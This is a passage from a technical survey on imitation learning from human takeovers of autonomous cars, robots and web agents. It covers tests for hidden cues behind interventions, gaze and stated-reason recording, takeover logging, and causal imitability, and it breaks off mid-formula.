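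Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model predicts takeovers, because takeovers are rare. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people carrying out 400 tasks on websites with an AI agent. They trained models to predict from the screen and the history whether the user would step in at the agent's next action. The best model was right on 85.3% of test steps, the same as a rule that never predicts a takeover. Its F1 score, which combines the share of takeovers it predicted with the share of its takeover predictions that were right, was 0.302, compared with 0.257 for a rule that always predicts a takeover.

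Huq and colleagues split their data by task, so the same people could appear in both training and test data, and a model could benefit from learning their personal habits. Holding out whole overseers prevents this, but the held-out overseers' takeovers can still depend on other overseers' corrections if they all correct the same robot while it learns. In the simulations of *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026), one user's corrections changed the robot's behavior, which changed the mix of reasons for which other users stepped in. Developers can avoid this by freezing the policy while they collect data for the test.

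The extended predictor should receive only candidate cues that existed before the takeover and were recorded in the same way at moments without one. If drivers write notes only after takeovers, for example, the existence of a note reveals that a takeover happened. *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) followed the first half of this rule. It predicted how drivers would respond when a simulated car asked them to take over, using only data from the ten seconds before the request, including eye movements, heart rate, skin conductance and vehicle data. Heart rate would be an unusual candidate cue for takeovers that drivers start themselves. It is not a reason to brake, but it may jump when the driver hears a siren, so it could show that the driver noticed something without showing what.

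### What the gain measures

Let T be the takeover, O the agent's observation and C the candidate cue. The lowest expected log loss that any basic predictor can reach is H(T | O), the uncertainty about the takeover that remains once O is known. For the extended predictor it is H(T | O, C). The difference is the conditional mutual information between takeover and cue:

H(T | O) − H(T | O, C) = I(T; C | O)

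It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the cue adds nothing to what the observation already reveals about the takeover.

In the earlier example of 1,000 junctions, the driver took over on 43% of the 170 approaches with cars stopped at the kerb and on 3% of the other 830. The uncertainty is 0.986 bits per approach in the first group and 0.207 bits in the second, so the best log loss is

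0.17 × 0.986 + 0.83 × 0.207 ≈ 0.339 bits

A predictor that also received the siren would give a 90% chance of a takeover on 100 approaches and about 1% on the other 900. Its log loss would be

0.1 × 0.469 + 0.9 × 0.088 ≈ 0.126 bits

Knowing about the siren therefore improves the prediction of takeovers by 0.213 bits per approach. If developers had only the imperfect siren detector described earlier, the gain would fall to about 0.127 bits, because a poorly recorded cue looks less important than it is.

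Real predictors do not reach these minimums. The measured gain equals I(T; C | O) plus the basic predictor's excess loss minus the extended predictor's. A badly trained basic predictor can therefore create a gain where the cue adds nothing, and an extended predictor that overfits hours of audio can hide a real gain. To check for a spurious gain, one can retrain the extended predictor with audio from randomly chosen other moments. If the gain remains, it did not come from the sounds.

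A gain that passes this check shows that the agent's observations lack some information relevant to predicting takeovers. The overseer may still have acted on something other than the cue that tends to occur with it. If there is no gain, the test shows only that this recording of the cue did not help this predictor.

### Why takeovers can look unpredictable

When the basic predictor scores badly, the overseer may be responding to a hidden cue, but may also be intervening at random. Suppose one driver brakes at a random tenth of all junctions, and another brakes just as often but only for sirens that the car's sensors cannot detect. If the sirens are unrelated to anything the car observes, the two logs are statistically identical, so no analysis of the observations and takeovers alone can tell the drivers apart.

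The predictor may also fail because it is too weak or the log is too small. Developers can check this by relabeling the real recordings with a known rule, such as a takeover whenever the gap ahead falls below ten metres. If the predictor cannot learn a rule of realistic difficulty from the same amount of data, its failure on real takeovers is only weak evidence that the overseers used hidden cues.

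Different overseers may also react differently to the same scene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people identical recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Participants saw the robot's map, camera feeds and status display, and could step in once per run to give it a new waypoint. From this same view, the 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 people with intermediate experience and the five experts, who gave the robot more time to free itself.

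In Korkmaz and Bıyık's model of the gate, the chance of a takeover is Φ(d − c), where d is the advantage that the person sees in taking over, c is the effort of doing so, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If d is 1, an overseer with c = 0 takes over 84% of the time and one with c = 2 only 16%. A log that pools equal numbers of both has a takeover rate of 50%, which looks like pure chance. Developers can measure how much these differences between overseers matter by adding the overseer's identity to the extended predictor, but they must then test on new drives by the same people.

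Some web users in Huq and colleagues' study did not mention which brand of toothpaste they wanted until the agent started to choose another. The user and the agent were looking at the same page, but the preference was a hidden cue because nothing on the page showed it.

### Takeovers that depend on history

The agent's observation may also cover too short a time to predict takeovers. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues described earlier, recent progress predicted takeovers better than the quality of the robot's current action did. Participants, who were familiar with operating robots remotely, each supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks while it learned. They watched two camera views and took over with a hand controller.

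To score each moment, Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a strong reference policy for every task. Its value function V\*(s) estimates how promising a state s is, and Q\*(s, a) estimates the same for taking action a in that state. They judged the robot's current action by the ratio of its value to that of the reference policy's action, and measured progress over the last k steps as

V\*(s_t) − V\*(s_{t−k})

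Progress was lower before takeovers than elsewhere for every participant.

The researchers turned this into a simple rule that assigns takeovers one probability when recent progress is below a threshold and another otherwise. The table compares the rule with two alternatives on held-out data. Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the rule predicted.

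| Prediction based on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, at the overall human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Quality of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

History clearly helped, but more than four out of five predicted takeovers still did not happen. Sirens and phone calls are unlikely to explain this, because participants watched a simulation on a screen. More plausible reasons are the simplicity of the rule, differences between people and unpredictable timing. Participants were also instructed to step in when they judged progress insufficient, which may account for part of the pattern.

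In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people supervising a physical robot described similar reasons. They relied mainly on the robot stopping, slowing down or returning to places it had already explored, none of which is visible in a single camera frame.

If a policy receives only the current frame, developers can test whether adding the last few seconds of observations improves the prediction of takeovers. If it does, some of the information that the overseers acted on and the policy lacked is already in the log, so capturing it requires no new sensor.

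### Good scores that rest on a proxy

A predictor can also do well for the wrong reason. The next table gives log losses for three predictors trained on the streets in the siren example. The new district is again the one with more cars at the kerb and fewer sirens.

| Predictor receives | Training streets | New district |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and always predicts 10% | 0.469 bits | 0.215 bits |
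| Cars at the kerb | 0.339 bits | 0.482 bits |
| Cars at the kerb and the siren | 0.126 bits | 0.092 bits |

Using observations of the kerb improves predictions on the training streets, but in the new district it gives worse predictions than ignoring the street. A calibration check reveals the error, because the driver takes over at only 2% of the junctions where the predictor gives a 43% chance of a takeover. Developers should therefore hold out whole sites as well as overseers.

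If motorists on the training streets had stopped for every siren and at no other time, a predictor using only the view of the kerb would have had a log loss of 0.126 bits. The two-predictor test would then have found no gain from adding the siren, even though the driver responded only to the siren. Testing at a held-out site reveals such a proxy only if the proxy and the cue are related differently there. Motorists pull over for ambulances in most cities, so a predictor could pass at several new sites and still fail at one where many delivery vans park at the kerb.

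### Conditional independence tests

Developers can also test directly whether the takeover is independent of a recorded cue once the observation is known. The randomized conditional independence test (RCIT) passes the variables through random nonlinear functions, subtracts what the observation predicts, and checks whether the remainders are still correlated.

In *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) used RCIT on data they had deliberately confounded. One task was Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, whose state consists of 11 numbers. The policy that produced the data received all 11, but the researchers hid some from the learner. For each number, they tested whether it was related to the recorded action given the rest of the state, and to the next state given the action and the rest of the current state. Both tests rejected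 independence for every number, with test statistics far above those for random noise.

Both tests matter because a confounder must influence both the decision to take over and what follows. Suppose a dispatcher phones a safety driver, who takes over to return to the depot. The call predicts the takeover but does not change the traffic, so it does not confound the relationship between takeovers and danger. A siren would show up in both tests because it can affect both the driver's decision and the traffic.

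Juliani and colleagues also measured how strongly each number was related to future reward. Hiding the more strongly related ones tended to reduce the learner's return more. A standard agent's best average return fell from about 3,500 to 1,450 without the angle of the thigh joint, but only to about 3,300 without the forward speed.

The researchers could run these tests because they still had the numbers they had hidden, but a developer cannot run RCIT on something nobody recorded, such as a siren. Independence tests also become less sensitive as the observation grows, which is a serious limit for a policy that receives camera images. In a very large log, even a negligible relationship can be statistically significant, so developers should report the relationship's size in bits or compare it with noise, as Juliani and colleagues did.

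### Comparing many sites

*Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2025) presents a test that needs no record of the cue. Like negative controls in medical research, the test looks for traces that a hidden confounder leaves in other data. It requires data from many places, which the paper calls environments.

Karlsson and Krijthe write about treatments and outcomes. For a test fleet, the treatment would be the takeover, and the outcome might be the smallest gap to another vehicle over the next few seconds. The method starts by fitting two models at each site s:

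takeover ≈ ω_s · ψ(o)

outcome ≈ γ_s · φ(o, takeover)

Here ψ and φ are fixed sets of features computed from their inputs, and ω_s and γ_s are the weights that fit site s best. The method measures how strongly the two sets of weights vary together across sites. To estimate how large this measure would be by chance, it resamples the data 1,000 times and randomly re-pairs the takeover weights with the outcome weights.

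The central assumption is that the causes of people's actions and the causes of the outcome vary independently from place to place. Under this assumption, the weights should be unrelated if there is no hidden confounder. A hidden confounder affects both the actions and the outcome. For example, where sirens are common, drivers take over more often in scenes that look ordinary to the car, and those scenes are also more dangerous.

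If the weights do vary together, then there is hidden confounding, the changes are not independent, or both, but the test cannot show which. With takeovers, the changes might not be independent. For example, a company may tell its drivers to step in sooner in cities with dangerous junctions, which would link the weights even if the cars sensed everything.

The test can also miss a confounder, because it works only if the drivers' habits or the frequency of the hidden cue differ between sites. In simulations, adding sites improved detection faster than adding data at each site. When Karlsson and Krijthe fitted straight-line models to curved relationships, the false alarm rate rose above the intended 5%. More flexible models brought it back down but detected fewer real confounders.

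They also tested the method on records of twin births in the United States, using states as the sites and generating the treatments and outcomes from known factors. It detected hidden factors more often than two earlier methods, and its false alarm rate stayed below 5% when no factors were hidden. They caution that the method is not a complete solution.

### A second overseer with the agent's view

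People can take the place of the basic predictor. Developers replay moments from the log to a second overseer, showing only what the agent received, and ask whether they would take over. Each replay must stop before the original driver starts to act, and the set must include ordinary moments as well as takeovers. A comparison group judges the same moments with everything that was recorded, including sound. If that group agrees with the original driver much more often than the second overseer does, the agent is missing information that matters to the decision. Disagreement within the comparison group shows how much people differ even when they have the same information.

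This design helps to show whether predictions fail because a cue is hidden or because the predictor is weak. A person who sees motorists pulling over may guess that an ambulance is coming, even if the predictor has had too few examples to learn this. If people with the agent's view anticipate takeovers well and the predictor does not, the observations contain the information and the predictor has failed to use it. If both fail, a hidden cue is more likely, although the original driver may have been erratic.

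The second overseer must not know more than the screen shows. In the block-grasping experiment described earlier, matching the operator's view to the robot's did not help when the operator already knew where the block was. The screen should also show only what the policy receives. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) points out that if an interface shows people extra cues, demonstrations that are consistent given those cues can be inconsistent given the policy's inputs alone. If the policy receives only a list of tracked vehicles, for example, the screen should draw those vehicles and leave out the video.

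No published study appears to have made this full comparison for takeovers. Jiang and colleagues come closest, since their participants judged the same moments through the robot's sensors. But nobody judged those runs with a wider view, so the results show how people's judgments differ but not what information the robot's view lacked.

Other researchers have instead restricted what the original operator can see. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* recommends this as a direct way to find decisions that the recorded images do not support, and suggests that operators work remotely through the robot's own camera views. *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations* (2026) tested the effect on robots that push boxes. Policies trained on demonstrations by an operator who saw only the onboard camera stream substantially outperformed those trained on demonstrations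 by an operator who watched the robots directly, even though the restricted operator may have made worse choices for the task as a whole. This is evidence that the operator with the wider view acted for reasons the policy could not learn, but it does not identify those reasons.

None of these tests can prove that there are no hidden cues, and rare cues are especially easy to miss. If phone calls prompt one takeover in 1,000 and developers replay 200 takeovers chosen at random, there is an 82% chance that none of the 200 was prompted by a call.

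## Recording gaze, attention and stated reasons

Tests on a log can reveal that overseers used information missing from the agent's observations, but they can identify that information only if someone recorded it. Developers can learn more by tracking where overseers look or asking them why they took over. They can also avoid the problem by limiting overseers to the information the agent receives.

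### Turning eye movements into training data

People usually look at what they are about to act on, so an eye tracker can record clues to their reasons without giving them extra work. *GABRIL* trains policies on such recordings.

The tracker supplies one pair of screen coordinates for each video frame. From these, the method builds a mask, which is an image that is bright where the person was looking and dark elsewhere. Before rescaling to values between 0 and 1, the mask for frame i is

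ḡ_i = Σ_j α^|j| · N((x_{i+j}, y_{i+j}), γ²β^(−2|j|))

The sum covers frame i and a few frames on either side. Each term N is a round, blurred spot centered on the gaze point of one frame. γ sets the width of the spot, which allows for tracker error and for the size of the area a person sees sharply. Both α and β are below 1, so spots from more distant frames are fainter and wider. In the Atari experiments, α was 0.7, so a gaze point two frames away counted about half as much as the current one. The sum includes later frames because people often look at an object shortly before it matters. Spots overlap and add up where a person looks steadily, while quick jumps of the eye contribute almost nothing.

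The next step is to find out where the network "looks". The last image-processing layer of the policy network produces a coarse grid of activations, which are numbers that show how strongly it responds to each part of the image. The method averages their sizes at each position, normalizes the result and enlarges it to match the mask. Training then minimizes

L = L_BC + λ · L_GP

L_BC is the ordinary behavior cloning loss, and L_GP is the average squared difference between the activation map and the gaze mask. The weight λ sets how much the second term matters. The network learns to predict the person's action while responding to the same parts of the image the person looked at, and it needs no eye tracker after training.

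The argument for this method assumes that gaze does not respond to irrelevant features:

P(g | do(s, t)) = P(g | do(s, t′))

Here g is the gaze mask, s is the features that matter to the task, and t and t′ are two settings of the features that don't. For example, switching the brake light on the dashboard on or off should not change where the driver looks. *GABRIL* proves that the policy would then ignore irrelevant features too, if the gaze mask also determines everything the network extracts from the image. That second condition cannot hold in a useful policy, because a mask may show that the driver looked at a traffic light, but not whether the light was red. *GABRIL* acknowledges this, and also that experts sometimes look at distractions, so the support for the method comes from its experiments.

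The experiments used 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of people driving in CARLA, a driving simulator. The researchers trained eight networks per game with each method and tested each network 100 times. They also repeated the experiment with the previous action shown on the screen, as de Haan and colleagues had done. The table gives the average improvement over plain behavior cloning across the 15 games.

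| Method | Ordinary games | Previous action on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze mask (GABRIL) | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| Random hiding of objects (OREO) | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| Random switching-off of activations, guided by gaze (GMD) | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| OREO and gaze mask | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| GMD and gaze mask | 22.7% | 32.7% |

The gaze mask helped most when there was a misleading feature to ignore, but it did not recover all of the lost performance. In Q\*bert, plain cloning scored 8,646 in the ordinary game and 3,597 with the previous action on screen. The gaze mask raised the second score to 5,840, recovering less than half of the loss. In the ordinary versions of a few games, such as Road Runner, it slightly lowered the score. In CARLA, it improved the driving score by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% under new combinations of weather and lighting, but the researchers trained only one network per method.

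The method does not address the copycat problem. A mask shows where to look in an image, but the misleading information may lie in how the same part of the image changes between frames.

### Human gaze and its substitutes

A robot usually has several cameras, and its operator may be looking at something that none of them shows. In *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) avoided this mismatch by having people control a two-armed robot through its own cameras. The 20 participants watched one of three views at a time on a screen with a built-in eye tracker, and provided 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks. Software worked out where each gaze point would fall in the other two views. If it found no reliable match, it used the center of the image.

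Pani and colleagues used the recordings to fine-tune a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns images and a written instruction into movements. Such models divide an image into patches and give each patch a share of their attention. The gaze term in the loss penalized differences between these shares and how the person's gaze was distributed over the patches. In 100 trials on each of 18 tasks, average success rose from 48.1% to 58.6%, and success did not fall on any task.

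Pani and colleagues tried other attention targets on six of the tasks to check whether the improvement came from human gaze or just from concentrating the model's attention somewhere.

| Target for the model's attention | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| All patches equally | 49.5% |
| The center of the image | 55.5% |
| Gaze predicted by another network | 67.2% |
| Recorded human gaze | 73.5% |

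Recorded gaze worked best, but predicted gaze gave more than half as much improvement. The model succeeded in 73.5% of trials when the gaze term had a weight of 0.001, but in only 38.0% when the weight was 10, far below the result without gaze. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) found the same pattern using only predicted gaze. Average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, rose from 82.0% to 90.8% with a small weight and fell to 41.6% with a large one.

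*AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) replaces the eye tracker with a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. The model receives sample frames from a demonstration and describes the task and the objects that might matter. Another program tracks those objects, and the vision-language model picks out the ones that were important for the expert's action. The resulting saliency map, which marks the important places, serves the same purpose as a gaze mask.

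They tested this on the CARLA recordings from *GABRIL*. The driving score was 62.4 on familiar routes and 30.2 on new ones, compared with 47.8 and 12.2 for plain cloning. Both scores were about two points higher than the best from any method that used human gaze. That margin is smaller than the standard errors of 3.9 and 2.8 points, so the experiment shows only that the model's choices were about as useful as human gaze.

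This result seems to conflict with Pani and colleagues' experiment, in which recorded gaze had the advantage, but the two studies used different substitutes for it. Pani and colleagues' predictor estimates where a person would look, while Gong and colleagues' model also receives the expert's action and infers which objects explain it. The studies also used different tasks and networks. Gong and colleagues add that gaze marks a single point, although people notice much through peripheral vision.

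The substitutes have a more basic limitation for hidden cues because they compute their masks from images and actions already in the log. The masks can help a network use those images better, but they cannot add anything about what a particular driver knew when taking over, whereas recorded gaze is new evidence about the driver.

### Gaze when the cue is off camera

Recorded gaze can only direct the network to something in the image. Suppose the safety driver hears a siren and looks toward the cross street, where a building hides the ambulance. The mask will highlight the building. A policy trained on the mask still receives only the camera image, so at best it can learn the average of the driver's behavior with and without a siren.

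Gaze data might at least stop the car from braking for cars at the kerb if the driver never looked at them. But motorists who suddenly pull over attract attention, so the driver may well have looked, and the mask would then direct the network to the proxy feature. Drivers look at anything that might be informative, which often includes proxies.

Gaze is useful as a warning that the agent's cameras may have missed something. If a driver looks through a side window that no camera covers and then brakes, the reason may be outside the recorded images. To detect this, developers need to know which directions the agent's cameras cover and where the driver is looking relative to the car, which they can get from eye-tracking glasses or a camera in the cabin. They also need to know how often the driver looks outside the cameras' view in ordinary driving.

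Suppose something outside the cameras' view prompted 20 of 100 takeovers. Drivers looked outside that view shortly before 12 of these 20, and before 8 of the other 80 as part of routinely checking their surroundings. Among the 20 takeovers preceded by such a look, 60% had an off-camera cause, compared with 20% of all takeovers. Developers can use these looks to decide which takeovers to ask about first, though a look is not enough to establish the cause of any single takeover.

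Existing datasets are little help in developing such a warning. The *GABRIL* researchers told participants to look only at the monitor while playing and driving, and discarded episodes in which they were distracted. Pani and colleagues' operators worked from a screen that showed only the robot's cameras. These choices make the masks cleaner, but they exclude the glances that might reveal a hidden cue.

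Some cues cannot be identified from gaze. A driver who remembers that a school is about to let out may look straight ahead. A sound may make the driver look around, but the recording will not show what the driver heard.

### Markers and spoken explanations

Overseers can also say what mattered. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), a person teaching a robot arm sticks small printed markers on the relevant objects and talks during the demonstration, saying, for example, "pick up the cup". The robot uses the markers to locate those objects, and a vision program finds the objects the person mentions.

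Training has two stages. In the first, the robot learns from images in which everything except the relevant objects is blacked out, and it also learns to work out the markers' positions. In the second, another network learns to extract the same information from the complete images, so the robot needs neither markers nor speech when it works alone. The researchers also edit the markers out of the training images so that the robot does not learn to depend on them.

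Dai and colleagues use a simple linear model to explain why this information helps. If the cup always stands next to a bowl in the demonstrations, many combinations of weights on their positions predict the person's movements perfectly. More demonstrations of the same kind cannot distinguish between these combinations, but a statement that the cup matters can.

The researchers tested the method with ten people who taught the robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. Each person had five minutes to teach with markers and speech, and five minutes to teach by demonstration alone. Using markers and speech reduced the average number of demonstrations from about 11 to about 9. The researchers then trained policies on samples representing seven minutes of teaching by each method. The robot succeeded in more than 77% of tests with markers and speech and about 40% without them. The study was small,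 with one task and nine test arrangements, and eight of the ten participants had worked with robots before.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a person may forget a relevant object or name an irrelevant one, and that some visual cues are subconscious or hard to put into words. The method can also use a person's words only to select from what the camera recorded, so if a safety driver says "siren", the vision program has no siren to find in the image. The markers are more flexible in principle, because the same part of the method could accept readings from other installed sensors. The researchers suggest pressure sensors, and a microphone would serve the same purpose in a car.

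### Corrections in words

Many robots already accept spoken corrections. The review *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes systems that change a robot's movement when a person speaks, then use the correction as training data. Most such corrections are instructions without reasons. An overseer who tells a self-driving car to "slow down" helps it at that junction, but one who says "I can hear an ambulance" also explains when it should slow down again.

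In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026), a person watches a video of a robot's failed attempt and describes a small change, such as moving left. The robot then makes that change on every later attempt. In two examples, the change lasts 0.5 and 0.2 seconds. This can fix an error that the robot makes consistently, but if the cause is present only sometimes, the correction will spoil some attempts that would have succeeded.

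Developers who feed explanations to a policy should also check that it uses what the explanations say. *RoboThink* (2026) describes a test in which a robot received feedback about a drift in its movements, then feedback describing the opposite drift. One existing model, Fast-WAM, changed its planned movement in the same direction both times, so it was responding to the presence of a message regardless of its content. A car trained on drivers' remarks could make the same error by braking at every remark, since drivers mostly speak up when something is wrong.

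### Reason codes and free text

In a test fleet, the simplest way to collect reasons is to ask for one after each takeover. The driver can pick a code from a short list or say a few words into a recorder. A list that only describes the car's mistakes would force drivers to misreport hidden cues, so it should include options such as:

- something the driver heard, smelled or felt
- something outside the cameras' view
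- a message or instruction
- knowledge of the place
- a change of destination
- comfort or preference
- not sure

Preference may be the most common stated reason. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) cites a study of everyday driving in which most driver-initiated takeovers adjusted the car's behavior to the driver's wishes and had nothing to do with traffic. Professional safety drivers may take over for different reasons, but without a separate code for preference, takeovers of this kind would look like corrections of driving errors. Free text is still useful because it can reveal reasons missing from the list.

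Some systems infer the reason instead of asking. *DRARL* (2025) searches the recorded movements of surrounding road users for movements that explain a disengagement, and trains the policy on a simulation built around them. If it finds none, it classes the disengagement as casual and discards it. Like the simulated replays described earlier, this could discard takeovers whose cause the car did not record. In the siren example, the search might also select the cars at the kerb as the explanation.

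*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) trains a driving model on takeovers whose stated reasons are reliable. Fixed rules trigger each takeover when the car follows badly, risks a collision or fails to restart, and the expert's internal logic supplies the explanation in words. The explanation therefore matches the cause by design, which isn't guaranteed when a human overseer explains a takeover.

### How accurate stated reasons are

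People can give confident but wrong explanations of their own choices. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked.

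In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. People missed most of the swaps. Many explained why they preferred the face in their hand, sometimes naming features that the face they had chosen did not have.

Some reports may still be reliable. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report accurately on what they are attending to during a task or immediately afterward. They are less accurate when they have to reconstruct why they acted. "What did you notice just before you braked?" is therefore a better question than "Why did you brake?" A driver can report hearing a siren without analyzing the decision to brake. Subtler influences, such as the way another car drifts in its lane, are more likely to go unreported.

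None of these studies involved takeovers, and safety drivers also have a motive to justify themselves, since admitting that they were daydreaming and took fright would sound unprofessional. Developers could measure the error rate in stated reasons directly by playing a siren on randomly chosen approaches in a driving simulator. Because the choice is random, they can estimate how many takeovers the siren causes and compare that with the number drivers attribute to it.

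Until such measurements exist, it makes sense to treat a stated reason as a claim to check. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) does this for robots that receive corrections in conversation, treating a person's statement as a hypothesis until the robot's observations support it, contradict it or allow the robot to check it. A car could check "there was a cyclist on the left" against its stored video, but it would need a sound recording to check a report of a siren. A lack of evidence from the car's own sensors would be a poor reason to reject the driver's account.

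Even imperfect reasons can improve training. In the earlier example of 1,000 junctions, the siren caused 90 takeovers, 72 with cars at the kerb and 18 without. Suppose drivers report the siren in 60 of the 72 and 15 of the 18, and developers leave these 75 approaches out of the training data. The learned rate of braking with cars at the kerb then falls from 43% to 12%. In the district with more cars at the kerb, the car would brake at about 7% of junctions instead of 23%. But on the training streets it would brake for only about 10 of the 100 sirens, down from 35. Leaving out these approaches removes most of the mistaken tendency to brake for cars at the kerb, but the car still can't detect ambulances. Developers can learn from the drivers' reasons which sensor to add.

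### What to store for each takeover

The survey *Physical AI* recommends that logs separate the periods before, during and after human control and record what triggered each takeover, the proposed and executed actions, and the outcome. The logs should also include the overseer's reason.

| Field | What to store |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The time of the takeover, the control that the overseer used, and any warning from the agent |
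| Proposed action | What the agent would have done, at each step before and during human control |
| Executed action | The command that reached the motors, and whether it came from the human, the agent or both |
| Outcome | What happened until some time after the agent regained control |
| Reason | The overseer's code or words, and how long after the takeover they gave them |

The record should start well before the takeover. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) compares two ways of teaching a robot to recognize when it needs correction. In runs where the robot acted alone, a classifier trained on the situations during human corrections detected a need for help in none of 10, while one trained on the moments just before takeovers did so in all 10. By the time a person is correcting the robot, the situation no longer resembles the one that prompted the takeover. The cue the person acted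 on is also more likely to appear in those earlier moments.

Logging the proposed action during a takeover requires the policy to keep running. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the robot keeps predicting actions on the same schedule while a person controls it, so the log pairs its unexecuted predictions with what the person did. The operator can inspect the latest prediction on a display. If they then hand back control, the system marks that prediction as accepted and does not treat it as a mistake. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) lets a person push against a robot arm without switching the policy off, and records the policy's commands, the person's corrections and the forces.

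An overseer may have had good reason to take over even when the agent's proposed action looks safe. Korkmaz and Bıyık point out that people have to decide before the robot acts, so they rely on what they expect it to do. An overseer may take over to prevent a turn that the robot was not going to make. The agent cannot observe this expectation either, but developers can capture part of it by recording what the agent's display showed at the time.

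The action an overseer executes is not always the right one. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' experiment, the human's action was better than the robot's in between 51.8% and 69.9% of corrections, as estimated by a well-trained reference policy. The outcome therefore needs its own field. The overseer's purpose also matters. *Physical AI* distinguishes pulling back to protect something from showing how to finish a task, and a robot that copies every protective withdrawal as a demonstration may learn to give up on tasks.

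Developers should also collect reasons at some moments when drivers did not take over. If the log records sirens only at takeovers, nobody can tell how often drivers heard a siren and judged it safe to continue. The predictor tests described earlier also need these records.

### Showing the overseer only what the agent receives

Developers can withhold the hidden cue from the overseer instead of recording it. If the overseer sees only what the agent observes, the cue cannot influence the overseer's decisions, so behavior cloning does not average over hidden reasons. The overseer may still be inconsistent or mistaken, but more data can reduce the effect of random errors.

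As in the replays with a second overseer, the screen must match the policy's input, and the overseer must not bring other knowledge to the task. In live supervision, the overseer can also pick up clues from the room, such as the sound of the robot's motors. Pani and colleagues' setup comes close to meeting the requirement, since operators see only the robot's camera images. They see one view at a time while the policy receives all three, so at any moment they have less visual information than the policy. The study did not compare them with operators who could see the robot directly, so it did not measure the restriction's effect.

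Restricting the overseer to the car's video can also make corrections more instructive. On the training streets, 80 of the 170 junctions with cars at the kerb had a siren. A cautious overseer who watched only the video might decide to brake at all 170, which would cover 80 of the 100 sirens but cause 90 needless stops. The cars at the kerb would be this overseer's actual reason for braking rather than a proxy for it, so the policy could learn the rule correctly. In a district where parked cars are common, the overseer would soon notice that they are a poor sign of a siren and stop braking for them. The new corrections would teach the policy to do the same.

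But this overseer would still miss the 20 sirens without cars at the kerb, all of which a driver in the car could have heard. Overseers are often used because they have the very information that confounds the training data. Losing that information may be acceptable in a simulator or an enclosed workspace, but on a public road it would remove a protection that other people depend on.

Remote driving can separate the two roles. In *Learning from Disengagements* (2025), a person drove the car from a distance while a safety driver sat inside and could take control. The study covers 183 takeovers, which were significantly more frequent with the least experienced remote drivers. Most of the improvement came within the first 500 km. Inexperience therefore explains part of the total, but the study does not measure how many takeovers resulted from something the remote driver could not see or hear.

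A test fleet could use the same arrangement to supervise a learning agent. A remote overseer with the agent's view would supply the corrections for training, and a safety driver who can see the full surroundings would step in when the remote overseer missed something. The safety driver's takeovers would go into a separate file as evidence of what the car's sensors miss. The fleet would have to pay two people per car. The training data would also have a gap, because each run the safety driver cut short would end just before the agent and the remote overseer had to deal with the danger.

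## When an agent can imitate someone who sees more

Limiting overseers to the agent's view makes their corrections learnable but discards anything else they could have noticed. The limit is sometimes unnecessary. For example, a car without a microphone can match a driver who reacts to horns if its cameras show whatever makes other drivers honk. Researchers in causal inference have worked out how to tell, from a diagram of what influences what, when such a substitution is possible.

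They call a task imitable if an imitator can match the expert's performance using only what it observes. Zhang and colleagues make this precise for a reward Y that the imitator never observes. The learner must be able to compute a policy π from the recorded data such that

P(y | do(π)) = P(y)

in every world that fits the causal diagram. The right side is the distribution of rewards when the expert acts, and do(π) means that π replaces the expert's way of choosing actions. The definition requires equal results, not equal actions.

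### The car horn

Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2021), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, use a driver who reacts to car horns. The traffic in front (F), behind (B) and at the side (S) is each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The horn is their exclusive-or,

H = F ⊕ B ⊕ S

which is 1 when an odd number of the three are 1. The driver's action X copies the horn. The reward is 1 if X equals F ⊕ B ⊕ S and 0 otherwise, so the driver always earns 1.

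A car that can see in all three directions doesn't need to hear the horn. Each combination of F, B and S in its data always goes with the same action, so behavior cloning learns the driver's rule exactly and also earns 1. Without the side camera, the horn is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for any given F and B. Every policy then earns 0.5 on average, no matter how much data the car has.

The exclusive-or makes this an extreme case, because two of the three views provide no information about the horn. In real traffic, a partial view would usually help a little.

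### The test for a single decision

A path in a causal diagram is a series of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A path through a common cause or an intermediate step creates an association, and conditioning on that variable (comparing only cases in which it has the same value) closes the path. A collider, a variable with two of the path's arrows pointing into it, keeps the path closed, and conditioning on it opens the path. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank are unrelated, but among cars that won't start, those with a full tank are more likely to have a flat battery.

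Zhang and colleagues' test, the π-backdoor criterion, looks for a set Z of observations, all available before the action, such that

(Y ⊥ X | Z) in the diagram without the arrows leaving X

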